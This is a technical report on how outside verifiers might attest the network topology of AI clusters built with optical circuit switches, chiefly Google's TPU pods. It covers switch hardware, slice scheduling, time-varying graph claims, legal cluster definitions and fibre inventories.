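# Attesting the Topology of AI Clusters That Use Optical Circuit Switches

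## Optical circuit switches in AI clusters, and what topology attestation means

An optical circuit switch (OCS) joins pairs of optical fibres on command by steering light from one into the other, without converting the light into electrical signals or reading the data it carries. Google uses these switches to connect its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for machine learning, into clusters of several thousand. The switches can change their connections within milliseconds, so the same chips can work as one large machine and later as dozens of small ones without anyone moving a cable.

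A cluster's topology is the pattern of direct links between its chips. Attestation is signed evidence about a system's state that a remote party can check. In topology attestation, the company that runs the cluster (the operator) states how its chips are connected, and an outside party (the verifier) receives evidence to check that statement, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's word alone. If the cabling is fixed, an inspector could in principle record the topology in one visit. Optical circuit switches can reconfigure the links from one job to the next, so that record could be out of date as soon as the next job starts.

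There seems to be no published work on attesting the topology of an optically switched cluster. Existing descriptions of the switches cover cost, speed and failures. Anyone working out how a verifier might check the topology has to reason from hardware descriptions that Google published for other purposes.

### Packet switches and circuit switches

Most datacentre networks use packet switches. A packet switch converts incoming pulses into bits, reads the destination address on each packet and sends the packet out of the port that leads there. Any machine on the network can therefore reach any other, and the cabling hardly changes from year to year.

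An OCS only joins ports in pairs. If port 5 is joined to port 92, everything that enters at port 5 leaves at port 92 until someone changes the setting. Each such light path is a cross-connection, and the full list of current cross-connections is the switch's port map. Because no electronics process the signal inside the switch, it works at any data rate and with any protocol. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the delay it adds is little more than the travel time of the light, about 5 nanoseconds per metre of fibre, whereas a packet switch of equal throughput would add tens or hundreds of nanoseconds. However, a port can connect to only one other port at a time, and changing that connection takes milliseconds, which is far too slow to do for each packet. This is not much of a problem for machine-learning training, because the chips repeat the same pattern of communication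 throughout the job.

This simplicity mostly helps a verifier. The port map completely describes what an OCS is doing, whereas a packet switch's behaviour depends on its forwarding rules and on every packet that arrives. But nothing in the light path reads an address, so the map shows which ports are connected but doesn't identify the chips attached to them.

Google's own switch, Palomar, has 136 ports on each side. A beam crosses it as follows:

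1. The light arrives through a fibre whose end sits in a two-dimensional grid with the ends of the other fibres. A lens in front of it turns the spreading light into a thin, parallel beam.
2. The beam crosses open space to a tiny gold-coated mirror, one of an array on a silicon chip. Voltages tilt the mirror about two axes, which aims the beam at a chosen mirror in a second array.
3. The second mirror also tilts about two axes. It turns the beam so that it meets the output lens at the right angle.
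4. That lens focuses the light into the output fibre.

Each beam needs more than one mirror, because it has to land in the right place and enter at the right angle. The mirrors are micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS). Each chip carries 176 of them, of which Google uses the best 136, and factory calibration stores the voltages for all 18,496 pairings of an input with an output. A controller receives the connection commands, and feedback from cameras corrects the mirrors' aim. The loss is typically below 2 decibels, so more than 60% of the light gets through. Google fits a circulator at each end of a link to separate outgoing from incoming light, so a single fibre can carry light in both directions at once.

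Tilting mirrors are one of several ways to build an OCS. Urata and colleagues compared the main technologies as they stood in 2022, and the table lists Palomar alongside them.

| Switch | Ports | Time to switch | Keeps its connections without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Palomar (tilting mirrors) | 136×136 | milliseconds | no |
| Other tilting-mirror switches | 320×320 | milliseconds | no |
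| Piezoelectric switches | 384×384 | milliseconds | no |
| Robotic patch panels | 1,008×1,008 | minutes per connection | yes |
| Guided-wave switches | 16×16 | milliseconds | no |
| Wavelength switches | 100×100 | nanoseconds | yes |

Commercial switches of the time generally took between 10 and 20 milliseconds. The differences in switching time in the third column matter for verification because a robot that needs minutes to move one plug cannot rearrange a cluster between two closely spaced inspections, while a mirror switch could leave its declared arrangement and return to it in well under a second. This inference is based only on switching times; the chips at either end of a link take longer than the mirrors to bring it back into use.

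### How a TPU v4 pod fits together

The fullest public description of an optically switched AI cluster is still the set of papers that Google's engineers published between 2022 and 2024 on the TPU v4 generation, which has been in use since 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains how the cluster is built from the bottom up.

Four TPU chips share a circuit board and one host computer. Sixteen such boards and their hosts fill a rack, where copper cables join the 64 chips into a block called a cube, which is four chips long, four wide and four high. The cube is the smallest unit that the optical switches can rearrange, and its internal wiring never changes. Google also considered blocks of 512 chips, but these would not fit in one rack, while 64 chips fit comfortably.

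Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, and each of those chips has one link leaving through that face, so a cube has 96 outward links. These links run from the rack to the optical switches over optical fibre.

The number of switches follows from the shape that Google wanted. In a torus, a row of chips that runs off one side of the block comes back in on the opposite side, so that every row closes into a ring. To close a ring inside a single cube, a switch must be able to join the link at one end of a row to the link at the other end, and so both links have to reach the same switch. The 96 links therefore form 48 pairs, and each pair goes to a switch of its own:

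6 × 16 ÷ 2 = 48 switches.

Each cube uses two ports on every switch. A Palomar switch has 128 ports in regular use, plus eight spares for testing and repairs, so it can serve 64 cubes. At 64 chips per cube, a full pod has 4,096 chips and 6,144 optical links. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the system's capital cost and less than 3% of its power.

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the labelling scheme for this wiring. Each link's label gives its cube, its dimension (x, y or z), an index from 0 to 15 for its position on the face, and its direction (in or out). Each switch's label gives only a dimension and an index, because every link that reaches the switch shares both. No switch can therefore join an x link to a y link, or position 3 on one cube to position 7 on another, unless someone moves a fibre. A verifier who could confirm the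 fibre runs could rule out many arrangements before checking any port maps. The paper does not include this last point, which is an inference from its wiring plan.

Few jobs need a whole pod. The set of chips joined to run one job is called a slice. Any two cubes can be neighbours in the torus, so the scheduler can build a slice from whichever cubes are free. For example, four cubes in four corners of the hall can form a slice of 256 chips. The previous generation had fixed cabling, so the same job had to wait for 256 contiguous idle chips. In the newer pods, an inspector can infer very little about the topology from where the racks stand, because adjacent racks may have no optical link between them and racks at opposite ends of the hall may be direct neighbours in the torus.

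A list of the cubes in a slice does not determine its topology. Google offers a "twisted" torus, in which the links that close the rings reconnect at a shifted position. Jouppi and colleagues measured the rate at which every chip in a slice could exchange data with every other. Twisting raised it by a factor of 1.63 on a slice of 4×4×8 chips and 1.31 on one of 4×8×8. The two versions use the same chips, copper cables and fibres, and differ only in their port maps and the routing tables that go with them.

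### From a request to a connected slice

Zu and colleagues also describe the software that turns a user's request, such as 512 chips in an 8×8×8 shape, into a working slice.

The request goes first to Borg, the scheduler that assigns machines to jobs across Google's datacentres. Borg queues the job, and when its turn comes it picks eight free cubes and publishes a request to connect them. A separate service, the Pod Manager, polls Borg for these requests. It gives each cube a position in a 2×2×2 arrangement, works out which cubes are neighbours along each dimension, and derives the cross-connections needed. This shape needs eight on each of the 48 switches, or 384 in total. The Pod Manager compares these with its stored copy of the current configuration and sends commands only for those not already in place. If a port turns out to be faulty, the Pod Manager rejects the selection and Borg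 proposes other cubes.

The mirrors then tilt, and the Pod Manager confirms to Borg that the light paths are complete. Borg sends the user's program to the machines only after this confirmation. Before the program starts, a health check runs a small sample workload on each machine and compares physical readings, such as the quality of each link, with fixed thresholds.

Finally, a software library called libtpunet sets up the network from inside the user's job. It scans every chip for its immediate neighbours, combines the results into a topology and confirms that it matches the one the user requested. It then numbers the chips and loads a forwarding table onto each. The chips need these tables because they themselves pass packets from neighbour to neighbour over the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), the fast network that links TPU chips directly. Once the two ends of each link complete a handshake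 in hardware, the job can begin. The topology and forwarding tables stay fixed until the job ends.

If a machine fails, Borg moves the job to healthy cubes and the sequence runs again. Such failures were a main reason for adopting the switches, because a training job stops when any one of its chips stops. Zu and colleagues estimate that a job on 1,024 host computers would need each host to be available 99.9% of the time with fixed cabling, but only 99% with optical switching. Reconfiguration is therefore routine, with many tens of thousands of cross-connection changes per pod per day. An operator who gave it up to make verification easier would lose much of the switches' benefit.

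The sequence leaves several descriptions of one topology: Borg's request, the Pod Manager's plan, the port maps in the switches, and the neighbours that libtpunet finds from the chips' side. These come from different layers, so they could be checked against one another. However, they all come from the operator's own software, which Google wrote to keep jobs running, not to convince an outsider. Port maps also wouldn't show jobs smaller than a cube, which need no optical connections and made up 29% of the slices that Jouppi and colleagues sampled on a day in November 2022.

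### The second network

TPU chips can also communicate, more slowly, through their host computers over the datacentre network, which links machines within and between pods. Google uses optical switches there too. In a conventional design, large groups of packet switches called aggregation blocks connect through a central layer of packet switches called the spine. Google replaced the spine with Palomar optical switches, so light passes straight from one aggregation block to another. Urata and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a single network of this kind can contain up to 256 optical switches and that the design had been in production for nearly a decade. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports that the design cut capital cost by 30% and power by 41%.

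Liu and colleagues put the bandwidth of the ICI within a pod at 50 to 100 times that of the datacentre network. When a model is too large for one pod, Google trains it on several, using the ICI inside each pod and the datacentre network between them.

This limits what a verifier can conclude from the pod's optical switches. Jouppi and colleagues describe slices as having "air gapped network isolation" from one another, which is a fair description of the ICI, since no light passes between two slices unless a switch joins them. But the hosts of both slices may still be able to exchange data over the datacentre network, so a verifier can use the pod's port maps to confirm that the chips have no fast path between them, but not to rule out every path.

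### Where things stand in late 2026

Pod sizes have varied since TPU v4. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 8,960 chips per pod for the v5p generation, 256 for the sixth generation, Trillium, and 9,216 for the seventh, Ironwood. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, describe an Ironwood pod as 144 cubes of 64 chips joined by optical switches, which is the basic scheme of the TPU v4 papers at more than twice the size. They also calculate that at least 130 of the 144 cubes should be fully working for 95% of the month. A verifier should therefore expect some installed chips to be absent from the largest jobs at any given moment for reasons unrelated to concealment.

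Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026 and split it into two lines. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes TPU 8t, the training line, as a torus of up to 9,600 chips. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that a pod of this size fills 300 racks. That works out to 32 chips per rack, half as many as in TPU v4, so a rack no longer corresponds to a 64-chip cube.

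TPU 8i, which mainly serves trained models to users, uses a layout called Boardfly instead of a torus. Copper cables connect eight four-chip boards into a group of 32 chips, and optical switches link 36 such groups directly to one another. The 36 groups hold 1,152 chips, of which at most 1,024 are active at once. A message between two chips in a pod of 1,024 needs at most seven hops, compared with up to 16 in a torus of that size.

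| System | Chips per pod | What the optical switches join | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 64 cubes of 64 chips, as a torus | in use since 2020 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 144 cubes of 64 chips | generally available |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | slices of a torus; block size not given | coming soon |
| TPU 8i | 1,152 | 36 groups of 32 chips, as Boardfly | coming soon |

The status column follows Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the company's product page, which in mid-November still marked every eighth-generation system as "coming soon".

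Switch counts for the newer pods are harder to establish than chip counts. The TPU v4 wiring uses 48 switches, each with two ports for every cube. If Ironwood kept that wiring, each switch would need 288 ports, but Palomar has only 128 in regular use. Google must therefore have used larger switches, more switches or a different wiring plan. The choice affects how many devices a verifier would have to trust, but it cannot be determined from the TPU v4 papers.

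The slower network between pods has also changed. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8t connects pods through a dedicated network called Virgo instead of Google's general datacentre network. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, Virgo can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single fabric, and Google's software can spread one training cluster over more than a million chips. The fastest network still doesn't extend beyond a pod, but pod size is now a weaker guide to the size of the largest job.

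Google is no longer the only user of TPUs. SemiAnalysis describes a push to sell them to outside customers, beginning with Anthropic and extending to Meta, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* gives Google's own count of nearly 100 customers. That count does not show how many pods are in buildings that Google does not run, since a customer may rent capacity in a Google datacentre. A pod's location matters for attestation because it determines who controls the switches. A customer renting a slice may want proof of the topology, while one with a pod on its own premises may be the operator that has to supply that proof.

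Outside Google, optical switching is still at the stage of proofs of concept and early testing, according to the research firm Cignal AI, whose forecast ServerNews reports. The firm expects most deployments to remain inside Google's infrastructure until the end of the decade. It expects limited use in clusters built on graphics processors (GPUs), where adopting it brings considerable technical difficulties, but still forecasts annual sales of at least $2.5 billion by 2029. Meta has experimented with the technology, and the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares datacentre hardware designs, has started a project to speed its adoption. For now, a verifier who could attest Google's design would cover most AI clusters that use optical switching.

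### How attestation works

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a 2023 document on remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards. The device under examination is the attester. It collects facts about itself, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware it started with, and signs them with a private key that in a good design never leaves the hardware. The signed facts are the evidence. The manufacturer vouches for the device and its key in endorsements, and also supplies reference values, the fingerprints that correct firmware should produce. The verifier checks the signature, compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result. The relying party then decides what to do based on that result. In the inspection of an AI cluster, one organisation may well be both the verifier and the relying party.

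A signature does not expire on its own, so a dishonest operator could present last week's evidence as current. The verifier usually prevents this by sending a new random number, called a nonce, which the attester must include in the evidence it signs. The evidence therefore cannot be older than the nonce. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps, and markers that a trusted source periodically sends to every participant.

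Freshness is harder to ensure for a port map than for firmware. Firmware usually stays the same for weeks, so a check in the morning is a reasonable guide to its state that afternoon. A port map may change before the verifier finishes checking the signature. A nonce would show that the switch signed the map after the verifier asked for it, but not how long those connections had been in place or how long they lasted afterward.

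A signature shows only that a particular key signed a particular statement. If a switch correctly reports that it has joined port 5 to port 92, and a technician has moved the fibre behind port 92 to another rack, the evidence is authentic but the verifier's picture of the cluster is wrong.

Topology adds a difficulty because each connection belongs to two devices. A chip can attest its own firmware unaided, but the claim that 512 specific chips form a closed torus involves all of those chips, the 48 switches between them and the fibres, which cannot sign anything. The claim also requires that no other link leads out of the slice. RFC 9334 covers composite devices, such as a router whose main unit collects evidence from the cards in its chassis and passes it on together. A slice is somewhat similar, but a router's cards stay in their slots for long periods, whereas a slice exists for one job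 and its cubes then join other slices.

### Why the connections matter as well as the chips

Counting chips is easier than attesting topology and already gives an upper limit on the computing power available, so a verifier might reasonably ask whether attestation is worth the effort.

The same number of chips can be put to very different uses. In the sample from November 2022, slices of 2,048 chips or more made up 8% of the total, while 29% were smaller than one cube. Compliance with an agreement that limited the size of a single training run, or that allowed a site to serve models but not to train large ones, would depend on how the chips were grouped, which an inventory would not show. Topology is relevant because large-scale training depends on fast links. In Ironwood, the linked chips come close to being one computer, because 9,216 of them share 1.77 petabytes of directly addressable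 memory through optical switches (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025).

The other use is to verify isolation. A company that rents a slice for a confidential model may want assurance that no other customer's chips are linked to it. Google's engineers list this isolation as a benefit of optical switching, but tenants currently have to take Google's word for it.

Topology does not show what a slice is computing. A torus of 512 chips could be training a new model or running a weather simulation. Training across pods also weakens the link between the size of a slice and the size of a job, and networks like Virgo will probably weaken it further. It seems fair to treat a verified topology as a bound on how much tightly coupled computing an operator has assembled. This is more informative than an inventory, but much less informative than knowing the workload.

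### An open problem

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists the attestation of disaggregated machines as an unsolved problem. A disaggregated machine has parts that sit in separate enclosures and work together over a network. A TPU slice fits this description closely, and optical switching makes it harder to attest than most such machines, because the list of parts changes from one job to the next.

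The clearest step for TPUs since then concerns individual systems. By early November 2026 Google had announced TPU 8tx, a version of the 8t for governments and regulated companies with sensitive data. Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026) relays an interview in which Mark Lohmeyer, a vice-president at Google Cloud, called it the company's first TPU with confidential computing, which isolates data in hardware even while the chip processes it. He said the complete system also undergoes remote attestation to confirm that it is what it is claimed to be.

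This supplies TPU systems that can identify themselves to an outsider, which a topology scheme would need. How far "the complete system" extends is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that TPU 8tx uses the Boardfly layout, which in the 8i depends on optical switches to join its groups. If the 8tx does the same, every machine in a pod could pass its check while the connections between groups remained unverified, unless the evidence also included the switches' port maps. Nothing in Infobae's account of the announcement suggests that the evidence includes them.

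## Choosing what the attestation should claim

Before an optical switch signs its port map, the operator and the verifier need to agree on what the evidence should prove. In a pod whose connections change many thousands of times a day, "these 4,096 chips form one cluster" could mean that the chips are connected now, that they were connected at some point last month, or that the operator could connect them this afternoon. A regulator and a customer renting a slice will often care about different meanings.

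An operator could usefully make four kinds of claim:

- A snapshot: these were the connections at this moment.
- A connection history: these were all the connections between two dates, with the times at which each began and ended.
- A bound on the possible topologies: the installed fibres and switches cannot form any topology outside this set.
- A separation claim: between two dates, this group of chips had no connection to that group.

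### The four claims as graphs

A graph is a set of points (vertices) and a set of lines joining pairs of them (edges). Here the vertices V are the chips and the edges are the direct links between chips. One graph is enough to describe a cluster with fixed cabling. With optical switching, the edges depend on the time t:

G(t) = (V, E(t))

E(t) is the set of links in place at time t, and G(t) is the snapshot at that time. The connection history from t₀ to t₁ is G(t) for every t in that period. The topology changes only when a switch makes or breaks a connection, so the operator can write the history as a starting snapshot and a list of timestamped changes. A later section covers how to record the history reliably.

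Mathematicians call this object a time-varying graph. *Time-Varying Graphs and Dynamic Networks* (Casteigts, Flocchini and colleagues, 2010) brought together the theory on it, most of which came from studying networks of buses, satellites and social contacts.

Two more sets are useful. The first is the union of all the links that existed during the period:

U = ⋃ E(t), for t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁

A pair of chips belongs to U if a direct link joined them at any time between t₀ and t₁. *Emergence through Selection* (2011) calls this the footprint of the network over a chosen window. The footprint omits when each link existed and whether any two links existed at the same time. The second set, P, contains every link that the installed fibres and switches could form. A verifier would establish P by inspecting the cabling. Network engineers already distinguish the wiring from its current use. *Performance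 trade-offs in reconfigurable networks for HPC* (Teh, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the wiring the physical topology and the circuits currently set up the logical topology.

The sets are nested:

E(t) ⊆ U ⊆ P

Every link in a snapshot taken during the period is in the union by definition. Every link in the union is in P, because a switch cannot form a link that the wiring doesn't allow. The second step fails if someone moves a fibre during the period, so a bound on the possible topologies also needs evidence that the cabling didn't change.

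The links in P cannot all exist at once, so P is not a topology. In a TPU v4 pod, each switch joins 64 "out" links to 64 "in" links. It could make 64 × 64 = 4,096 cross-connections, but only 64 at a time, and there are 64! (about 10⁸⁹) ways to choose a full set. A pod therefore has too many possible topologies to list, and the operator would have to state the bound as a rule, such as "no link can lead from this pod to that one".

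Because of this nesting, a verifier can carry some conclusions over from one claim to another. If P contains no link between two chips, no snapshot contains one either, so a bound on the possible topologies is the strongest evidence that the chips were not connected. It is also the weakest evidence that they were, because a link in P may never have existed.

### How large is a pod running 64 separate jobs?

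Suppose a TPU v4 pod is running 64 jobs at noon, each on its own cube. No cube has an optical link to any other, so the largest connected group is 64 chips. Single-cube jobs are common, and slices of 64 chips made up 14% of the sample Jouppi and colleagues took in November 2022.

The port maps would still look busy, because a cube that runs as a full torus closes its own rings through the optical switches. Each cube then has 48 cross-connections back to itself, so the pod has 64 × 48 = 3,072, the most its wiring can support. A verifier who counted only the ports in use could not tell this pod from one running a single job on all 4,096 chips.

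If the pod ran nothing but these jobs all day, the union would also consist of 64 separate cubes. But suppose it ran two-cube jobs in the morning and evening. In the morning, the switches joined cube 1 to cube 2, cube 3 to cube 4, and so on. In the evening, they joined cube 2 to cube 3, cube 4 to cube 5, and so on, with cube 64 joined to cube 1. No more than 128 chips were connected to one another at any time, but the day's links together form a ring through all 64 cubes.

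Data could not have travelled all the way round this ring. Data starting in cube 1 could reach cube 2 in the morning, then go from cube 1 to cube 64 and from cube 2 to cube 3 in the evening. By the end of the day it could be in four cubes, or 256 chips.

| Measure | Chips |
|---|---|
| Largest connected group at noon | 64 |
| Largest connected group at any moment that day | 128 |
| Chips that data from one cube could have reached over the optical links by the end of the day | 256 |
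| Largest connected group in the union of the day's links | 4,096 |
| Largest connected group that the wiring allows | 4,096 |

These figures follow from the published wiring plan and an invented schedule; they do not come from Google's operating records.

Which of these numbers to use as the size of the cluster depends on why the verifier is asking. It is 128 for a limit on the size of one job, and 4,096 for a rule about what the operator could assemble tomorrow. The 256 would matter to a customer who had used cube 1 and wanted to know where its data might have gone. The union seems the least useful measure of size, because in this example it describes a group of chips that never worked together. It is more useful as a quick test of separation, because if it contains no path between two groups, no data passed between them over these links.

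A different schedule could have spread the data much further. With two-cube jobs, each round of pairing can at most double the number of cubes that hold a piece of data, so six rounds could be enough to reach all 64 (2⁶ = 64). One way is to number the cubes from 0 to 63 in binary and pair those whose numbers differ only in one digit, using a different digit each round. After six rounds, data from every cube could have reached every other cube, although no snapshot would show a connected group larger than 128 chips. So a limit on the number of chips connected at once would not, by itself, stop the whole pod from contributing to one result. This does not show whether anyone could train a model at a useful speed this way.

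### When the order of connections matters

A switch might join cube A to cube B on Monday, then break that link and join B to cube C on Tuesday. Data can go from A to B on Monday, stay in B, and go on to C on Tuesday. Data cannot go from C to A, because the link between A and B is gone before anything from C can reach B. The union of the two days' links shows a path between A and C but doesn't show that it works in only one direction.

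Casteigts and colleagues call a route of this kind a journey; other authors call it a time-respecting path. It is a sequence of links and times, (e₁, t₁), …, (eₖ, tₖ), in which each link eᵢ exists at time tᵢ and the data starts crossing each link only after it has finished crossing the previous one. Casteigts and colleagues point out that journeys have a direction even when every link carries data both ways, and show that two points may be unable to reach each other in either direction although the union connects them. For example, if the link between B and C exists only on Monday, and the links from A to B and from C to D exist only on Tuesday, no data can pass between A and D.

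An operator who claims that two groups "were never connected" could therefore mean any of these:

- The union contains no path between them, even through other chips.
- No journey led from either group to the other.
- No direct link ever joined them.

Each statement implies the ones below it. A claim about direct links alone is too weak for most purposes, because data could pass through a third group. The claim about the union is the easiest to check because it requires no timing data, but an honest operator may fail it, as A and D do in the example above. The claim about journeys is the most precise and requires the full connection history. A customer worried only about leaks could also ask for just the half of that claim stating that no journey led out of its slice.

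All of this assumes that data can wait in a chip or its host until the next link appears. *Expressivity of Time-Varying Graphs and the Power of Waiting in Dynamic Networks* (2012) calls a journey direct if each link is available as soon as the data arrives, and indirect if the data has to wait. The topology is fixed during a TPU v4 job, so every journey within the job is direct, but a journey that continues into the next job is indirect.

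Google's system clears all the network's data buffers before a new session begins on the ICI, so data cannot wait there between sessions, and Zu and colleagues report that sessions never cross from one job to another. But this does not clear the chips' main memory, the hosts' memory or disks. Google's recovery procedure relies on keeping data between jobs: when a machine is about to drop out, a job saves a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) if it can, then resumes from the latest one on other cubes. To support a separation claim that spans several jobs, the operator would need evidence about memory and storage, which no port map contains. If the operator could prove that it had wiped everything between jobs and that the jobs shared no storage, data could only have moved directly between connected cubes, and the verifier would only need to check which cubes had shared a slice.

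The order of connections matters less over long periods. Casteigts and colleagues note that if every link in a connected union keeps coming back, every point can eventually reach every other. The cubes in a busy pod form new combinations every day, so the union over a month is probably a fair guide to where data could have gone, but the union over a single afternoon could be badly wrong.

A claim is also easier to check if the operator names the groups in it. If a "cluster over time" is a set of chips that can all reach one another by journeys, finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows, but checking a named set is easy. With 64 cubes a computer could probably do both, but checking a named set is still simpler and leaves less room for dispute.

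### What legal definitions mean by "connected"

Rules on AI clusters have mostly treated the network as fixed. The clearest example is US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own conditions, the rule covered machines in a single datacentre that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

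"Transitively connected" means that if A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C count as connected too. This is clear enough with fixed cabling, but the definition does not mention time, so it gives three different clusters when applied to a snapshot, to the union or to the possible links. It doesn't work for journeys, because reachability over time is not transitive. In the three-cube example, C can reach B and B can reach A, but C cannot reach A.

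The 64-job pod would have fallen below the order's reporting threshold on any reading. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 101,000 H100s. The pod's 4,096 TPU v4 chips are slower than H100s, and even 4,096 H100s would reach only about 4% of the threshold. The ambiguity would have mattered for a large site whose datacentre network also runs through optical switches. For example, a site might have the computing power of 120,000 H100s, with its switches currently leaving no fast link between two equal halves. It would count as two clusters, each too small to report, if judged by a snapshot of its topology, but as one reportable cluster if judged by the topologies its switches could form.

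The words "potential" and "theoretical maximum" suggest that the definition concerns the possible topologies, though "theoretical maximum" describes computing capacity, not connections. The order also used the definition to identify large models that foreign customers might train on American cloud services. That use seems to have needed a different claim, because it referred to the cluster on which a model "is trained", and the natural evidence would be the connection history for the training run.

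Executive Order 14148 revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a White House order of July 2025, defines a data centre project without referring to connections, as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. This order covers construction permits, not the reporting of clusters, but it shows that a rule can single out large AI sites without any evidence about topology.

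*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require states to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. The term covers any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between separate hosts or chassis, or have been networked to run workloads together.

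A single light path between two cubes would be enough to meet the bandwidth condition. Zu and colleagues report that one ICI link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is 400 Gbit/s, or 16 times the limit.

A pod, however, meets the condition about location because all its chips are in one place, so the 64-job pod is one cluster of 4,096 chips whatever the port maps show. This closes the loophole of splitting a site optically, but it also counts together chips that may never have worked together. The draft's definition is deliberately broad, partly to make it hard to spread training over several groups that each fall below the threshold. The draft also forbids states from breaking up or reassigning chips to escape the definition, and from rotating unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

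Topology still matters in two parts of the draft. First, each state would have to file a register of its clusters, including their "associated interconnects", and update it at least every 90 days. Even at 20,000 cross-connection changes a day, a TPU v4 pod would make 1.8 million in 90 days. A list of current connections would be out of date almost immediately, while a list of the installed fibres and switches could stay correct until the next update. The draft does not define "interconnects", but only the second list would make sense for an optically switched pod.

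The draft would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, a slice with the computing power of 1,600 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in 7.3 days. A connection history with the size and duration of every slice would therefore let a verifier calculate the maximum number of operations that any one job could have performed. But an operator could spread one training run over several jobs by passing a checkpoint from each job to the next. The verifier would then have to add up the operations of those jobs, and the history does not show which jobs worked on the same model.

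### Which claim suits which rule

A complete connection history isn't always necessary. For a rule against very large training runs, snapshots at random times that the operator cannot predict may be enough, because such runs last for days or weeks. If an operator used an oversized slice for 10% of a month, the chance that 30 random snapshots would all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Random snapshots are a poor test of separation, because a leak may require only a brief connection. If two slices were connected for one hour in a month, 30 snapshots would all miss it about 96% of the time.

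| Rule | Suitable claim | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer must get the slice it requested | Snapshot at the start of the job | Evidence that the topology stays fixed until the job ends |
| No training run may exceed a given size | Connection history, or snapshots at random times | A check on training spread over the datacentre network or over successive jobs |
| Operators must register clusters above a given size | Bound on the possible topologies | Evidence that nobody has moved a fibre since the inspection |
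| Two groups of users must not exchange data | Separation claim that runs until the operator has wiped the memory | Evidence about memory, storage and the datacentre network |
| Operators must declare sites above a given power or number of chips | None | Electricity readings or a count of the chips |

The claims also differ in how much they reveal. A connection history would give a verifier the size and timing of every job that used the optical switches, which an operator may regard as a trade secret. A bound on the possible topologies reveals almost nothing about customers, so it seems sensible to ask for the least revealing claim that fits the rule. The operator can sometimes make this easier by how it assigns the hardware. If two groups that must stay apart are in different pods that share no optical switch, the wiring alone shows that no ICI link joined them, and the verifier needs no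 records of what either group ran.

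## Taking inventory of fibres and ports

A TPU v4 pod may change its cross-connections tens of thousands of times a day, but the copper cables inside the racks and the fibres that run to the switches stay where technicians put them. A verifier who has recorded these cables and fibres knows every link the switches could form, without seeing any port maps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The lack of continuous monitoring matters less for cabling than for port maps, because someone has to walk up to a rack to move a fibre.

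There seems to be no published procedure for inspecting an optically switched pod. The procedure below is an inference from the wiring Google has described.

### What a complete rack contains

Each TPU v4 chip has six ICI links. According to Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, two of them run across the circuit board to neighbouring chips and the other four leave through connectors, so a rack of 64 chips has 256 connectors. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, counts the links in an Ironwood rack, which also forms a 4×4×4 block: 64 traces on the boards, 80 copper cables and 96 optical links. The two counts agree, since a copper cable takes up two of the rack's connectors and an optical link takes up one:

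80 × 2 + 96 = 256.

An inspector can check a rack against this sum. If 80 cables have both ends in the rack and 96 links go to the optical switches, they occupy all 256 connectors and leave none for an undeclared link. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy count 18 off-board connectors on each Ironwood board, two more than four chips with four outward links each would use, so the inspector would also have to find out what the other two are for.

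### How many fibres reach a switch

The switch end is harder to count because Google's papers use "port" in two senses. Zu and colleagues count 128 ports on each switch, and Jouppi and colleagues add the eight spares. But the switch has 136 fibre positions on its north side and 136 on its south side, and its mirrors connect only north positions to south positions. If each link used one fibre, with the 64 "out" links on one side and the 64 "in" links on the other, 72 positions on each side would be empty, rather than the eight spares.

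Liu and colleagues supply the missing detail. Each link has eight optical lanes and the transceivers put four on a fibre, so a link needs two fibres. One goes to a north position and the other to the matching south position, and the pair counts as one "duplex" port. The 128 links therefore fill 128 positions on each side and leave eight. The same reasoning reproduces their figures for how many switches a pod would need with other transceivers. A switch has 256 regular fibre positions, so:

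switches = 6,144 links × fibres per link ÷ 256

This gives 96 switches with standard transceivers, which need four fibres per link; 48 with the ones Google used, which need two; and 24 with a later design that needs one.

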